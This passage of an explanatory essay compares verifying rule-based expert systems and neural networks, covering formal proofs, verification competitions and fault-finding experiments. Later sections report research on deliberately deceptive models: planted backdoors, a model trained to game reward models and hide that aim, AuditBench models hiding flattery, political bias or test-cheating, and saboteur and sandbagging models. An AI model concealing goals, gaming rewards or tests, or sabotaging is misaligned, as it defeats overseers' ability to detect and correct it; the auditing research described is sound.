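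The simplest method tracks the range of each quantity. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(−x), so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows both neurons to output 1 at once, which no value of x can cause. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, warns that such approximations can lead to "stupid mistakes", but adds that the general approach works well in practice.

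Splitting the range at x = 0 removes the error. For x from 0 to 1, the second neuron is off and the first outputs at most 1, so y is at most 1. For x from −1 to 0, the neurons swap roles and the bound is again 1. The two halves cover every input, so the proof is complete. But every neuron that can switch may need its own split, so k such neurons can produce up to 2^k cases.

Bounding each neuron with a straight line avoids the split here. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds gives exactly 1, because the x terms cancel. This works because each line reflects how its neuron depends on x, which the plain ranges leave out. The most successful tools for verifying networks push straight-line bounds through all the layers and split neurons only where the bounds are too loose.

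Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, introduced a solver for such problems, and the result that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete comes from the same work. If somebody says which neurons are on and which are off for a supposed counterexample, the rest of the problem is a set of linear inequalities, which a computer can solve quickly. In the other direction, a network can encode a logical puzzle. For the clause "a or b or not c", let each letter be 0 or 1 and use the neuron ReLU(c − a − b). It outputs 1 when c is 1 and both a and b are 0, which is the only combination that breaks the clause, and it outputs 0 for the other seven. A network that subtracts all such outputs from 1 reaches 1 only if the puzzle has a solution. (A few more neurons are needed to reject inputs between 0 and 1.)

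So the rule base and the network can encode the same puzzle. The organisers of an annual competition for network verifiers use puzzles in this form to check the tools for bugs.

### The same worst case

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects several results of this kind. With the rule base added, the comparison looks like this.

| System | What the checker must settle | Difficulty |
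|---|---|---|
| Any program, or rules with unlimited room for facts | Whether it has a given behaviour | No method settles every case |
| A design with a fixed, finite set of states | Whether events always happen in a permitted order | PSPACE-complete |
| Yes/no rules whose conditions may contain "not" | Whether any case leads to a contradiction | NP-complete |
| A fixed ReLU network | Whether any allowed input breaks a simple property | NP-complete |
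| An idealised transformer whose attention picks one position at a time | Whether it has even a simple property | EXPSPACE-complete |

PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and theorists believe they are harder than NP-complete problems. EXPSPACE-complete problems can need memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

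Measured by worst-case difficulty, a fixed ReLU network is easier to verify than an ordinary program and no harder than a set of yes/no rules. It always stops after a set number of multiplications and additions, so nobody has to prove that it finishes. Worst-case difficulty alone therefore cannot explain why people find networks harder to verify than hand-written software. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* treats these worst-case limits as a reason to doubt that anybody can verify alignment in general, but the same limits apply to the software in aircraft and banks, some of which engineers do verify.

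Language models complicate the comparison because they write a piece of text, read it back in and continue. Agarwal (2026), cited in the same paper, shows that checking alignment properties is undecidable for AI designs that can imitate any program and NP-hard for networks that work in a single pass. A real language model can read only a limited amount of text, so the problem is decidable in principle, because a checker could test every possible input. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces and room for 100,000 of them has about 10^500,000 possible inputs, which is far too many to test.

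### Software written for proof

To prove something about a program, programmers usually make one argument that covers all inputs instead of checking each case. Suppose a hospital program adds up the doses a patient has received. The programmer writes next to the loop that the running total always equals the sum of the doses read so far. This is true at the start, when both are zero, and if it is true before a dose is added, it is true afterwards. It is therefore true at the end, for a list of any length.

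A statement like the one about the running total is called a loop invariant. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the main labour in one style of program verification is finding such statements, and in another it is writing long, detailed proofs. AI models have recently taken over part of both. The person who wrote a loop normally knows why it works, which is most of what a proof needs. The proof of one part of a program can rely on what has already been proved about another, so the work grows with the number of parts, not the number of possible inputs.

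Two projects show how far proofs about programs can go. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof covered roughly 8,700 lines of C code and took about 20 person-years, including work on reusable tools. It assumes that the hardware, some low-level code and the compiler (the program that translates C into machine instructions) are correct. CompCert, by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, is a compiler with a proof that its translation preserves what the original program does. It translates in small steps, each with its own proof. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested compilers on random programs, using about six years of processor time. They found wrong output from every other compiler they tested, but none from the proved parts of CompCert.

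Both teams designed their programs with a proof in mind, rather than trying to prove an existing program correct. The seL4 team, for example, designed the core to ignore interruptions most of the time, because otherwise the number of possible orders of events would have grown enormously. The rule of thumb among people who build secure systems is to restrict the methods of construction from the start rather than try to secure an arbitrary object afterwards.

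The Collatz problem illustrates why the rule makes sense. The process starts with a whole number, halves it if it is even, otherwise triples it and adds one, and repeats until the result is 1. The program takes a few lines, but as of late 2025 nobody had proved that it stops for every starting number. A programmer who needs a loop that is certain to stop can write one that counts down from 100. Another option is to restrict the inputs. Computers have confirmed that the Collatz process reaches 1 for all starting numbers up to 2^71, so the program is known to stop for any starting number that fits in the usual 64 bits.

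Training a neural network imposes hardly any restriction of this sort. The two-neuron network above was easy to verify because someone designed it to compute the absolute value of x, and anyone who knows this can see that the output stays below 1. Backpropagation might produce nearly the same function with a thousand neurons and weights such as 0.4983. No programmer would then know why the network works, and the prover would have to rely on splitting cases.

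Expert systems don't fit this explanation well. They were hand-written, but nobody seems to have proved anything about MYCIN or XCON comparable to the seL4 result. Their builders added a rule whenever the program got a case wrong, as Parnas complained, and half of the projects in the NASA survey had no written requirements that a proof could have started from. The move from rules to networks removed the option of writing provable programs, but the builders of expert systems had rarely used it.

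### No definition of a cat

A proof also needs a specification. For a network that recognises cats, that would mean defining a cat in terms of pixels, which nobody can do, and anyone who could might not need the network. Nobody can define the target of the car module that Seshia and colleagues described in terms of pixels either.

Researchers have settled for a weaker property. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues described what are now called adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. The following year, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues slightly changed each pixel of a photograph that a network had labelled a panda, and the network then labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Testing on ordinary photographs would not have revealed this weakness, because the network did well on them.

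Adversarial examples suggest a property that anyone can specify without defining what a panda looks like. Given a photograph that a person has labelled, the network must give the same label to every image that differs from the photograph by at most ε at each pixel. This property is called local robustness, and most proofs about image networks are proofs of it. Each proof covers only the images within ε of one photograph, and it shows that the network's label is correct only if the person's label is.

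Engineers can also restrict how they train a network to make its local robustness easier to prove, but this makes the network less accurate. For a competition described below, Kaulen trained image classifiers with a method that optimizes for provable robustness as well as accuracy. One classifier correctly labeled 83.54% of the test pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object. For 66.04% of the pictures, a tool could also prove that no change of up to 2 brightness steps out of 255 would alter the correct answer. For changes of up to 8 steps, the corresponding figures for a similar classifier were 57.19% and 35.49%. Classifiers trained without the restriction get well over 95% of the same pictures right, although tiny changes can usually fool them.

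The 2021 textbook describes a theorem that, for any network, there is another that behaves almost identically and for which simple interval bounds are tight. But the theorem's construction is probably exponential in the size of the input space, so it isn't a practical way to build such a network.

### Planted behaviour and complex predictors

The results so far are about what a checker can do in the worst case. Such cases may be rare, but a dishonest developer can produce them on purpose, as Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They consider a client who pays a developer to train a classifier. The developer can plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only for inputs carrying a secret signal. They prove that, if standard cryptography is secure, a client who can only run the classifier has no feasible way to tell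 it from an honest one.

A stronger version of the result holds even when the client can read all the weights and the training data. It applies only to certain training algorithms that rely on random choices, and the developer needs to control only those choices. Goldwasser and colleagues call this version a proof of concept.

Both results assume a malicious developer, so they aren't evidence that ordinary training hides anything. The first would also apply to a hand-written program that a client can run but not read. The second shows where networks differ most from rules. Anyone who read MYCIN's whole rule base would notice a rule that changed its advice for patients with a certain code in their record, but reading everything in the networks covered by the second result wouldn't reveal a similar change.

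A theorem by Shane Legg raises the possibility that no capable system could be simple enough to analyse. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg studied programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. He measured the complexity of a program or sequence by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and proved that a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must itself be at least about that complex.

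The argument is like Turing's. Given any predictor, one can write a program that runs it at every step and outputs the opposite of the digit it predicts. The predictor gets every digit of the resulting sequence wrong. The program is just the predictor plus a few extra lines, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some fairly simple sequence. Legg also proved that, beyond some level of complexity, no fixed system of mathematical axioms can prove that a given predictor is as powerful as it is.

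The theorem applies to any computable predictor, whether written as rules or trained as weights. If powerful prediction requires complexity, a rule base that predicted as well as a language model would also have to be very long. But the theorem concerns a predictor that can handle every sequence up to a given complexity, including sequences built to defeat it. A system that handles only sequences from medicine or English prose might need less complexity. Length also doesn't necessarily prevent proof, since people can prove things about long programs made of separate parts.

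### The verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has compared tools for proving properties of networks every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool scores 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven ranked tools and 16 sets of problems in the main track. A year later there were 13 tools and 24 sets.

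According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, which an AI coding tool wrote for a university team in two months, settled 3,108.

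The results for individual problem sets are more informative than the overall percentage, which is not a good guide to how much can be proved about real-world AI. The competing teams propose many of the problems and vote on which ones count, and almost a third of the total comes from a single set about two tiny networks. Some sets instead lower the percentage, because their designers removed the problems that were too easy.

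| Networks | Weights and other learned numbers | Property | Result for α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Same label when between one and all of the 150,528 pixel values change slightly | 18 of 18 proved |
| Networks for database look-ups and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | Errors stay within bounds, and for some, larger inputs give larger outputs | 194 of 194 proved |
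| Traffic-sign recognisers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same label after small changes to the pixels | 0 proved, 36 disproved, 9 unsettled |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label when every pixel changes by up to 1 step in 255 | 123 proved, 77 unsettled |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class for every point in a box around a sentence's rewordings | 418 proved, 662 disproved |
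| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | The certificate's safety conditions hold in every state of the system | 6 proved, 6 disproved |

The largest network is tested for the weakest kind of property, local robustness around 18 images. Only the controller problems require a property to hold everywhere, and their networks have a few thousand weights and between two and six inputs. The field's best-known successes, including Reluplex's test on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, also usually involve small networks with few inputs.

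A "disproved" result is useful because it comes with an input on which the network fails. For the traffic signs, the tools proved none of the 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36. The best of the three networks classified German traffic signs with 96.45% accuracy, so here too a good test score did not rule out failures on images very close to ordinary ones.

The tools themselves have bugs. The organisers recorded 180 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, one of them from α,β-CROWN. This count excludes an early version of one tool that failed badly because of a last-minute error. One set of problems, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its designers made hard to find, to catch tools that wrongly report a proof.

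On the vision transformer problems, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, against 123 for the competition's overall winner. This could be a real advance, but a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed because the designers had removed nearly all the images for which a counterexample was easy to find. The organisers also marked ten of ACT's answers to other problems as wrong.

A proof normally treats a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them, so the proof may not hold for the network as it actually runs. The same network can also give slightly different outputs on different software. In 2026 the organisers tightened their rules because a rounding allowance could make both "proved" and "disproved" count as correct for the same problem. A small program checks every step of the seL4 and CompCert proofs, so people don't have to trust whoever wrote the proofs. Ladner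 and colleagues hope eventually to require network verifiers to produce proofs that others can check in the same way.

### The gap to language models

The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million learned numbers, fewer than VGGNet-16, so size alone doesn't explain why nobody has proved a comparable property of a whole language model. Part of the difficulty comes from the transformer's attention step, which determines which earlier words matter for the current one. This step multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and straight lines approximate such products poorly. The tools left many properties of the competition's vision transformers unsettled, even though these networks are over 1,600 times smaller than GPT-2 and have only two or three layers. They get about 60% of their pictures right.

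Proofs about GPT-2 cover only parts of the model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method for checking whether an interpretability finding about attention, made on a single input, still holds when the numbers entering the layer change slightly. In the model's second layer, the method certified 47.9% of 480 attention look-ups for changes of up to 0.001, compared with 0.2% for a standard straight-line method. These results concern how one layer processes its inputs and are far from a proof about what the model writes.

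*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness to save time. Such a verifier, if it has no bugs, never proves a false claim, but it often returns "don't know". In a large language model, its bounds get looser from layer to layer, and it could return "don't know" for nearly every claim.

Language also makes it harder to say what to prove. With an image, "every pixel changes by at most ε" exactly describes a set of similar pictures, but there is no agreed equivalent for all the ways of rewording a question. For the sentence classifiers in the competition, a language model instead turns each sentence and a set of generated rewordings into lists of 30 numbers, and a box is drawn around the results. The proof covers only the small network that reads those numbers, not the language model that produced them. Some points in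 the box may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample might be something that no user could type.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that proof tools so far work only on small networks, and that most defences for language models have no provable guarantee. It predicts that people will eventually verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters. It also reports that there is no adequate mathematical model of changes that preserve a text's meaning, so it is unclear what many of those properties would be.

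## Experiments on finding faults in rule bases and networks

Without a proof, people mostly check a rule base or a network for faults by reading or testing it. A planted-fault experiment measures how well that works. Researchers put known faults into a system, give it to people or programs that don't know what the faults are, and count how many they find. Several groups did this with expert systems in the 1990s, and others now do it with language models.

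### Four kinds of anomaly

Much of the work on rule bases tested software that looks for anomalies, which are patterns in the rules that suggest somebody made a mistake. Alun Preece (2001), in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, describes four types:

- Redundancy: a rule makes no difference to what the program does. If one rule concludes r from p, another rule that concludes r from p and q adds nothing, because the shorter rule already covers every case.
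- Conflict: an allowed set of answers leads to incompatible conclusions, as when three rules together concluded both s and not s.
- Circularity: the reasoning runs in a loop, as with "if p, then q" and "if q, then p".
- Deficiency: the user can enter something that no rule deals with. A program might ask whether the patient is pregnant, for instance, and have no rule that uses the answer.

An anomaly isn't always a fault. Preece and Shinghal, in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, call anomalies "symptoms of probable errors". Two identical rules may mean that someone typed the same rule twice, or that one copy has lost the condition that made it different. A loop does no harm if the inference engine detects it and stops. A duplicate rule is usually harmless too, but Tsai, Vishnuvajjala and Zhang (1997) point out in *Verification and Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*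 that it makes a program like MYCIN count the same evidence twice. Under MYCIN's formula for combining certainty factors, two copies of a rule rated .5 would give a certainty of .75. Preece and Shinghal's methods apply only to rule bases without such numbers.

Some anomalies take little computation to find. For example, a checker can look up a condition in a list of possible inputs and conclusions to see whether anything satisfies it. Finding two rules that contradict each other requires comparing every rule with every other, which for 1,000 rules is about 500,000 comparisons. Anomalies that involve chains of rules take the most computation. Preece and Shinghal estimate that the number of paths to trace is b^d, where b is the average number of conditions in a rule and d is the average number of rules in a chain. With three conditions per rule, chains of two rules give 9 paths and chains of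 ten give about 59,000.

A checker needs some knowledge of medicine or engineering to do this, though very little. It can detect that "s" and "not s" are incompatible without any, but someone has to add the rule that a patient can't be both male and pregnant, which amounts to writing a small piece of the specification.

### Searching rule bases

Preece found only five studies that measured how well any of the available methods worked. He had taken part in two of them and developed one of the tools, so he was not a neutral reviewer, although he judged the field harshly.

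Kirani, Zualkernan and Tsai at the University of Minnesota planted faults in the specification, design and finished rules of a 41-rule program about chip manufacturing. A simple checker, which compared rules only two at a time, found 38% of the specification faults, 27% of the design faults and 19% of the faults in the rules. People who tested the program by hand found between 54% and 92%, depending on the method and the type of fault. The setup favored testing, because the program was small enough for the testers to try every possible case. The checker was also about as weak as a checker can be, and would have missed the three-rule conflict.

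Two other studies looked for existing faults. John Rushby and Judith Crow at SRI, a research institute in California, found real faults in a 100-rule program for diagnosing failures in an astronaut's jet backpack. At Concordia University in Montreal, Preece and Shinghal ran a tool called COVER, which follows chains of rules, on programs that other organisations had built. Preece's review covers four of them, with between 170 and 1,060 rules and other elements each: the same backpack program, a program that gives advice on adhesive tapes, a planning system for Britain's health service and a fault-finding system for Bell Canada. COVER found genuine and potentially serious faults in all four. Neither study shows what share of the faults was found, because nobody knew how many there were.

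Only one of the five studies measured how well people find faults by reading the rules. *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software*, which the contractor SAIC wrote for the US nuclear regulator and the electricity industry, describes a three-day experiment with 20 participants. They came from nuclear utilities, the regulator's training centre, a university and two contractors, including SAIC. Each worked on one of two real expert systems for nuclear plants, one that tracked emergency procedures at a boiling water reactor and one that assessed safety at a pressurised water reactor.

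All the participants used the same four methods. In some, they traced each requirement to the rules that carried it out, and in the others, they read the rules directly for errors. Half worked only by hand, and the other half also had the output of an automatic checker. According to SAIC, the groups had similar experience in nuclear engineering and software.

According to Preece's summary, the groups with a checker found almost twice as many faults as those without one, in 18% less time and with half as many false alarms. Groups that used VERITE, an improved version of COVER, found 59% of the planted faults. Groups that used MetaCheck found 69%, but MetaCheck was not yet a working program, so the researchers simulated what it would report if it had extra engineering information about the plants.

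People reading by hand found roughly a third of the faults, if 59% to 69% is almost twice what the other groups found. The experiment was small, with only ten people working by hand, but they were trained for the task and knew there were faults to find. Preece calls reading arguably the least reliable method, although a survey of business developers had found that they used it most.

Of the five studies, the one at the University of Savoie is the most informative for comparison with neural networks. *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, by Preece, Talbot and Vignollet, describes tests on GIBUS, a 207-rule program that monitored the batteries on satellites in low orbit. A badly managed battery could, in the extreme, destroy the satellite. Different people with experience of debugging expert systems each listed about 25 plausible faults, which gave three faulty versions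 of the program. The researchers ran three tools on each version. SACCO looked for conflicts and redundancies, a second tool looked for gaps in the knowledge, and SYCOJET generated test cases.

Together, the three tools found at least 61% of the faults in each version. The counts, calculated from the published percentages, were 16 of 26, 22 of 26 and 17 of 25, or about 71% overall. The tools' success depended mostly on the kind of fault.

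| Planted fault | What the three tools found |
|---|---|
| A rule refers to the wrong object | All of them |
| A rule tests for the wrong named value | More than 80% |
| A rule refers to the wrong property of an object | All in two versions, 1 of 3 in the other |
| A whole rule is missing | All in two versions, at least 2 of 3 in the other |
| A condition is missing from a rule | All in two versions, 1 of 2 in the other |
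| A condition appears twice or is slightly altered | None |
| A number in a rule is wrong | Very few, if any |

Logical checks can't catch a wrong number, because a wrong threshold doesn't make a rule inconsistent. Testing could have caught some of these faults, but SYCOJET did not choose test cases close to the thresholds, where a wrong number would show. So the tools did worst on the numbers, the part of a rule base that most resembles a neural network. SACCO could not have helped a physician who doubted the .8 in MYCIN's rule 037.

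The tools also differed in how much work they left for people. SACCO named the rule and the part of it that looked wrong, and the researchers needed about two hours per version to go through its reports. A failed test shows only that a result is wrong, so somebody has to trace the chain of rules back to find out why, which took two days per version. Preece and colleagues emphasise that the tools caught different faults, although two or more tools caught between 36% and 50% of all the faults found. Still, testing was the only method that revealed 16% of the faults, and another 12% would have been missed without SACCO.

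The researchers had a correct copy of GIBUS and compared each faulty version with it to find the right answer. Real projects have no such copy, so a developer would have to ask an expert each time. The Savoie team could not even reach the experts who had worked on GIBUS.

Preece concluded that the results of the five studies could hardly be combined, because the programs, tools and planted faults were all different. The programs were also much smaller than the largest systems. XCON had 17,000 rules by 1989, according to Tsai and colleagues, or about 80 times as many as GIBUS. They also describe a kind of fault that none of the four anomaly types covers, in which rules that are each correct can together lead to a wrong conclusion if they all reason from uncertain evidence.

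### Do readable models help people notice mistakes?

The nuclear engineers' only task was to find faults, while a doctor using MYCIN had to notice during ordinary work when the program was wrong about a particular case. Before chatbots became common, two research groups used simple statistical models to test whether a readable program makes such errors easier to notice, as people often assume.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that multiplied features such as floor area by fixed amounts and added the results. Some participants saw the formula, with either two or eight features, and others saw only the model's prediction. Everyone received the same predictions, so any difference in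 behaviour came from what people could see.

In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula understood the model well enough to guess its predictions better than the others did. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw a black box with eight features, even though they would have done better on ordinary apartments by accepting them.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, even though the $350,000 figure was on their screens. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole United States, gave the same result.

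Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimate before they saw any model, and those who then saw the formula corrected mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants read a note saying that the apartment was unusual. Among them, those who saw the formula did about as well as those who saw the black box, but no better.

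Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (*It's Just Not That Simple*, 2022) tested people closer to the models' likely users. They surveyed 168 school workers about models that predict which pupils will fail, and 168 people in the property business about models that predict which houses are expensive. Each participant used one readable model, either a decision tree or a formula, and one black box. The black boxes were random forests, which combine the answers of many decision trees. Some of the forests came with a chart showing how much each feature contributed to the answer.

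Participants predicted the model's output for a particular pupil or house and picked the feature that most affected its outputs overall. Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between readable models and black boxes on either task, and participants in both surveys rated the readable models as more confusing. People who saw a decision tree often picked the feature at the top of the tree as the most important, whether or not it was. Some participants misunderstood the second task and named the feature that mattered most for that one pupil or house, so the scores on that task are probably too low.

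Only the apartment experiments bear directly on checking, because Bell and colleagues measured whether people understood a model, not whether they caught its mistakes. Neither group tested a neural network or a rule base with hundreds of rules. The participants were users who had only a few minutes, not specialists examining a system for faults. Still, even a formula with two numbers did not help people see that one of them was misleading, and a printout of 500 rules seems unlikely to have done better.

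### A hidden objective in a language model

In a language model, researchers plant a behaviour, usually by training the model further on text prepared for the purpose. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in an "auditing game". One group trained a model to pursue an objective and keep it secret. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, even where those programs score answers wrongly. Four other teams tried to work out the objective, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded.

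*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) describes how the teams used a sparse autoencoder, among other techniques. This is a second network that splits the activity inside the first into thousands of components, called features. People can often label a feature, such as "flattery", by looking at the texts that activate it. Researchers have to train this second network to see what the first is doing, whereas MYCIN's programmers had to write a command to display what their program was doing.

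A human auditing game yields very few results because a team that has learned the answer can't play again. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, 2025) therefore replaced the teams with AI agents. An agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick with its first idea. When Anthropic ran many agents at once and had another program pool their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

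In one published example, the agent noticed from the interpretability tool that the model might recommend bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. Interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning, but only an auditor who has the training data can search it. Anthropic had also used the same game while developing the agent, so the 42% may overstate the agent's ability.

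In a separate test, another agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. It did this by producing many suspicious transcripts, which a person then had to read.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Testing a tool on one model with one secret gives little evidence of how good the tool is. AuditBench contains 56 models, all made from Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model with 70 billion weights. The researchers planted one of 14 behaviours in each model and trained it not to admit to that behaviour. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, are obvious, while others appear only in certain situations. One group of models subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another cheats on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers, and another grows increasingly defensive about the dignity of inanimate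 objects.

An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigates each target model. It can chat with the target, and in most runs it also has one extra tool. After writing about 25,000 word pieces, it names up to ten behaviours the target might have, and another language model decides whether any of them is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each target with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

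| Extra tool given to the agent | Runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forced opening words, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automatic auditor | 30.9% |
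| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without looking inside the network. Text completion gives the model plain text to continue, without the usual conversation format. Another tool asks it to write the user's next message, and the third makes it begin an answer with words the auditor has chosen. All three can bring out things that the model learned in training but avoids saying as an assistant. The helper model mattered because the agent used the tools poorly by itself. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it.

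The five interpretability tools did less well. They included sparse autoencoders and activation oracles (models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words). The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but hardly changed it on the others and slightly lowered it on the hardest.

Interpretability tools could matter a great deal for particular behaviours. Some models express scepticism about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turns to specific laws. In one such model, the agent with only chat found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of government, it found the behaviour in 8. Activation oracles brought this to 14, but two of the tools that don't look inside the model brought it to 15. None of the interpretability tools helped with models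 that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and behaved normally with everyone else. Asking one of these models to write the user's next message did help, because it kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic.

Extra information sometimes made results worse, as it had with the apartment prices. Agents that received the Petri summaries asked the model about a third as many questions of their own, and missed behaviours that the plain agent usually found. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them.

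The agents also sometimes failed to use evidence they already had. With the models that cheated on programming problems, the sparse autoencoder pointed to features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents went on to ask general questions about puzzles. With the models that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, the Petri summaries explicitly described the growing enthusiasm, but the agents reported flattery.

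The result depends heavily on how the researchers trained the behaviour into the models. Averaged over all tools, the agent found the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group is most like a future model with a fault that nobody planned. They warn that a benchmark built with only one training method could give false confidence in a tool.

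*The Model Organism Lottery* supports the warning with a more controlled comparison. It uses activation oracles to look for the same odd behaviours in models trained by different methods, with each behaviour equally strong whichever method was used. The oracles' success varied widely with the training method. No method made models consistently easy to interpret across behaviours, tools and types of network, although one often made them harder to interpret. The paper suggests that benchmarks of this kind may make interpretability look better than it is.

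One reason for the suspicion is that planted behaviours come from training on a single topic. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small, easily interpreted part of what goes on inside the network. A fault that arose from ordinary training might be more spread out and harder to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise says it is unclear whether tools that help auditors with planted behaviours also help with natural ones.

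The altered model may also differ from a normal model in other ways. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that researchers check both that the behaviour appears and that the model keeps its general abilities. It also lists what earlier studies measured, and for Marks and colleagues' hidden-objective model it lists only a measurement of the behaviour.

Auditors do better when the model isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the procedure that Anthropic uses before it releases a model. A person working with an auditing agent correctly identified three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal it, and did not flag two harmless ones. By contrast, Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 study in which auditors who could only talk to the models failed to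 identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

### 59% and 58%

The nuclear engineers who used VERITE found 59% of the planted faults, and the best tool in AuditBench led to a correct guess in 58% of runs. These figures measure different things, so they don't show that rule bases and networks are about equally hard to check. The first is the share of many faults that people found in a set of rules, while the second is the share of attempts in which one of ten guesses matched a single behaviour. The nuclear study also counted false alarms, whereas AuditBench did not penalise the AI agent for nine wrong guesses. The engineers spent three days on perhaps a few hundred rules, while a small AI model wrote about a long essay's worth of text on a network with 70 billion weights. A stronger agent might well have scored higher, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect some of the agent's trouble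 with tools to shrink as agents improve.

Searching a rule base for faults differs from searching a network mainly in what the searcher knows at the start. Logic defines what a conflict between rules is, so a program can look for every conflict in a rule base without any prior guess about what is wrong, and can identify the rules responsible for each one it finds. Weights don't contradict or repeat each other in any comparable sense, and there is no short list of possible faults in a network. An auditor has to notice something odd in the model's answers or internal activity and then describe it correctly. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, it is easy to check whether the evidence fits a guess, but hard to think of the right guess among so many possible ones.

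Logical checks find only some of the faults that matter, so the advantage of rules is smaller than this suggests. If someone had slipped a preference for one company's antibiotics into MYCIN, the rule would probably have been consistent with all the others, needed by the program, free of loops and based on findings that the program already used. COVER would have reported nothing. Somebody would have had to read the rule and question why it was there, and people reading rules by hand in the nuclear experiment missed about two-thirds of the faults. But the preference would at least have been written down in one place, in words that a pharmacist could understand.

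A fair test would plant the same fault in a rule base and in a network. *Pando* (2026) comes fairly close. It trains a language model to answer yes-or-no questions by applying a generated decision tree to the ten named fields in each question. An auditing agent sees ten questions, the model's answers and sometimes the output of an interpretability tool, and must predict the answers to new questions. The paper argues that if a tool struggles with such a simple hidden rule, it is unlikely to cope with a real audit. In an expert system, a tree that checks three fields in a row would be at most eight if-then rules, which a reader could learn in a minute.

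Both lines of research have also turned up faults that nobody planted. COVER found real faults in working programs, and Anthropic's auditing agents found odd habits in Claude Opus 4 before its release, including a drift towards what the company called a "spiritual bliss" state. Nobody knows how many faults remained in either case. The Concordia researchers could, however, give a developer the number of the rule that needed attention. A successful run in AuditBench ends with a description such as "flatters the user", and an auditor would still not know which of the 70 billion weights to change to remove the flattery.

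## The same task done by hand-written and learned systems

For a few tasks, engineers have built both a system that people can read, or at least look things up in, and a network that learned the same job. These pairs allow a fairer comparison than the planted-fault experiments, which tested rule bases and language models on quite different tasks. The best documented pairs concern aircraft collision avoidance, pneumonia and chess.

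### Collision avoidance by table and by network

ACAS X is a family of systems from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that detect an approaching aircraft and recommend a way to avoid it. The version for airliners tells pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, the version for drones, can also recommend turns. Its five horizontal advisories are a weak or strong left turn, a weak or strong right turn, and "clear of conflict".

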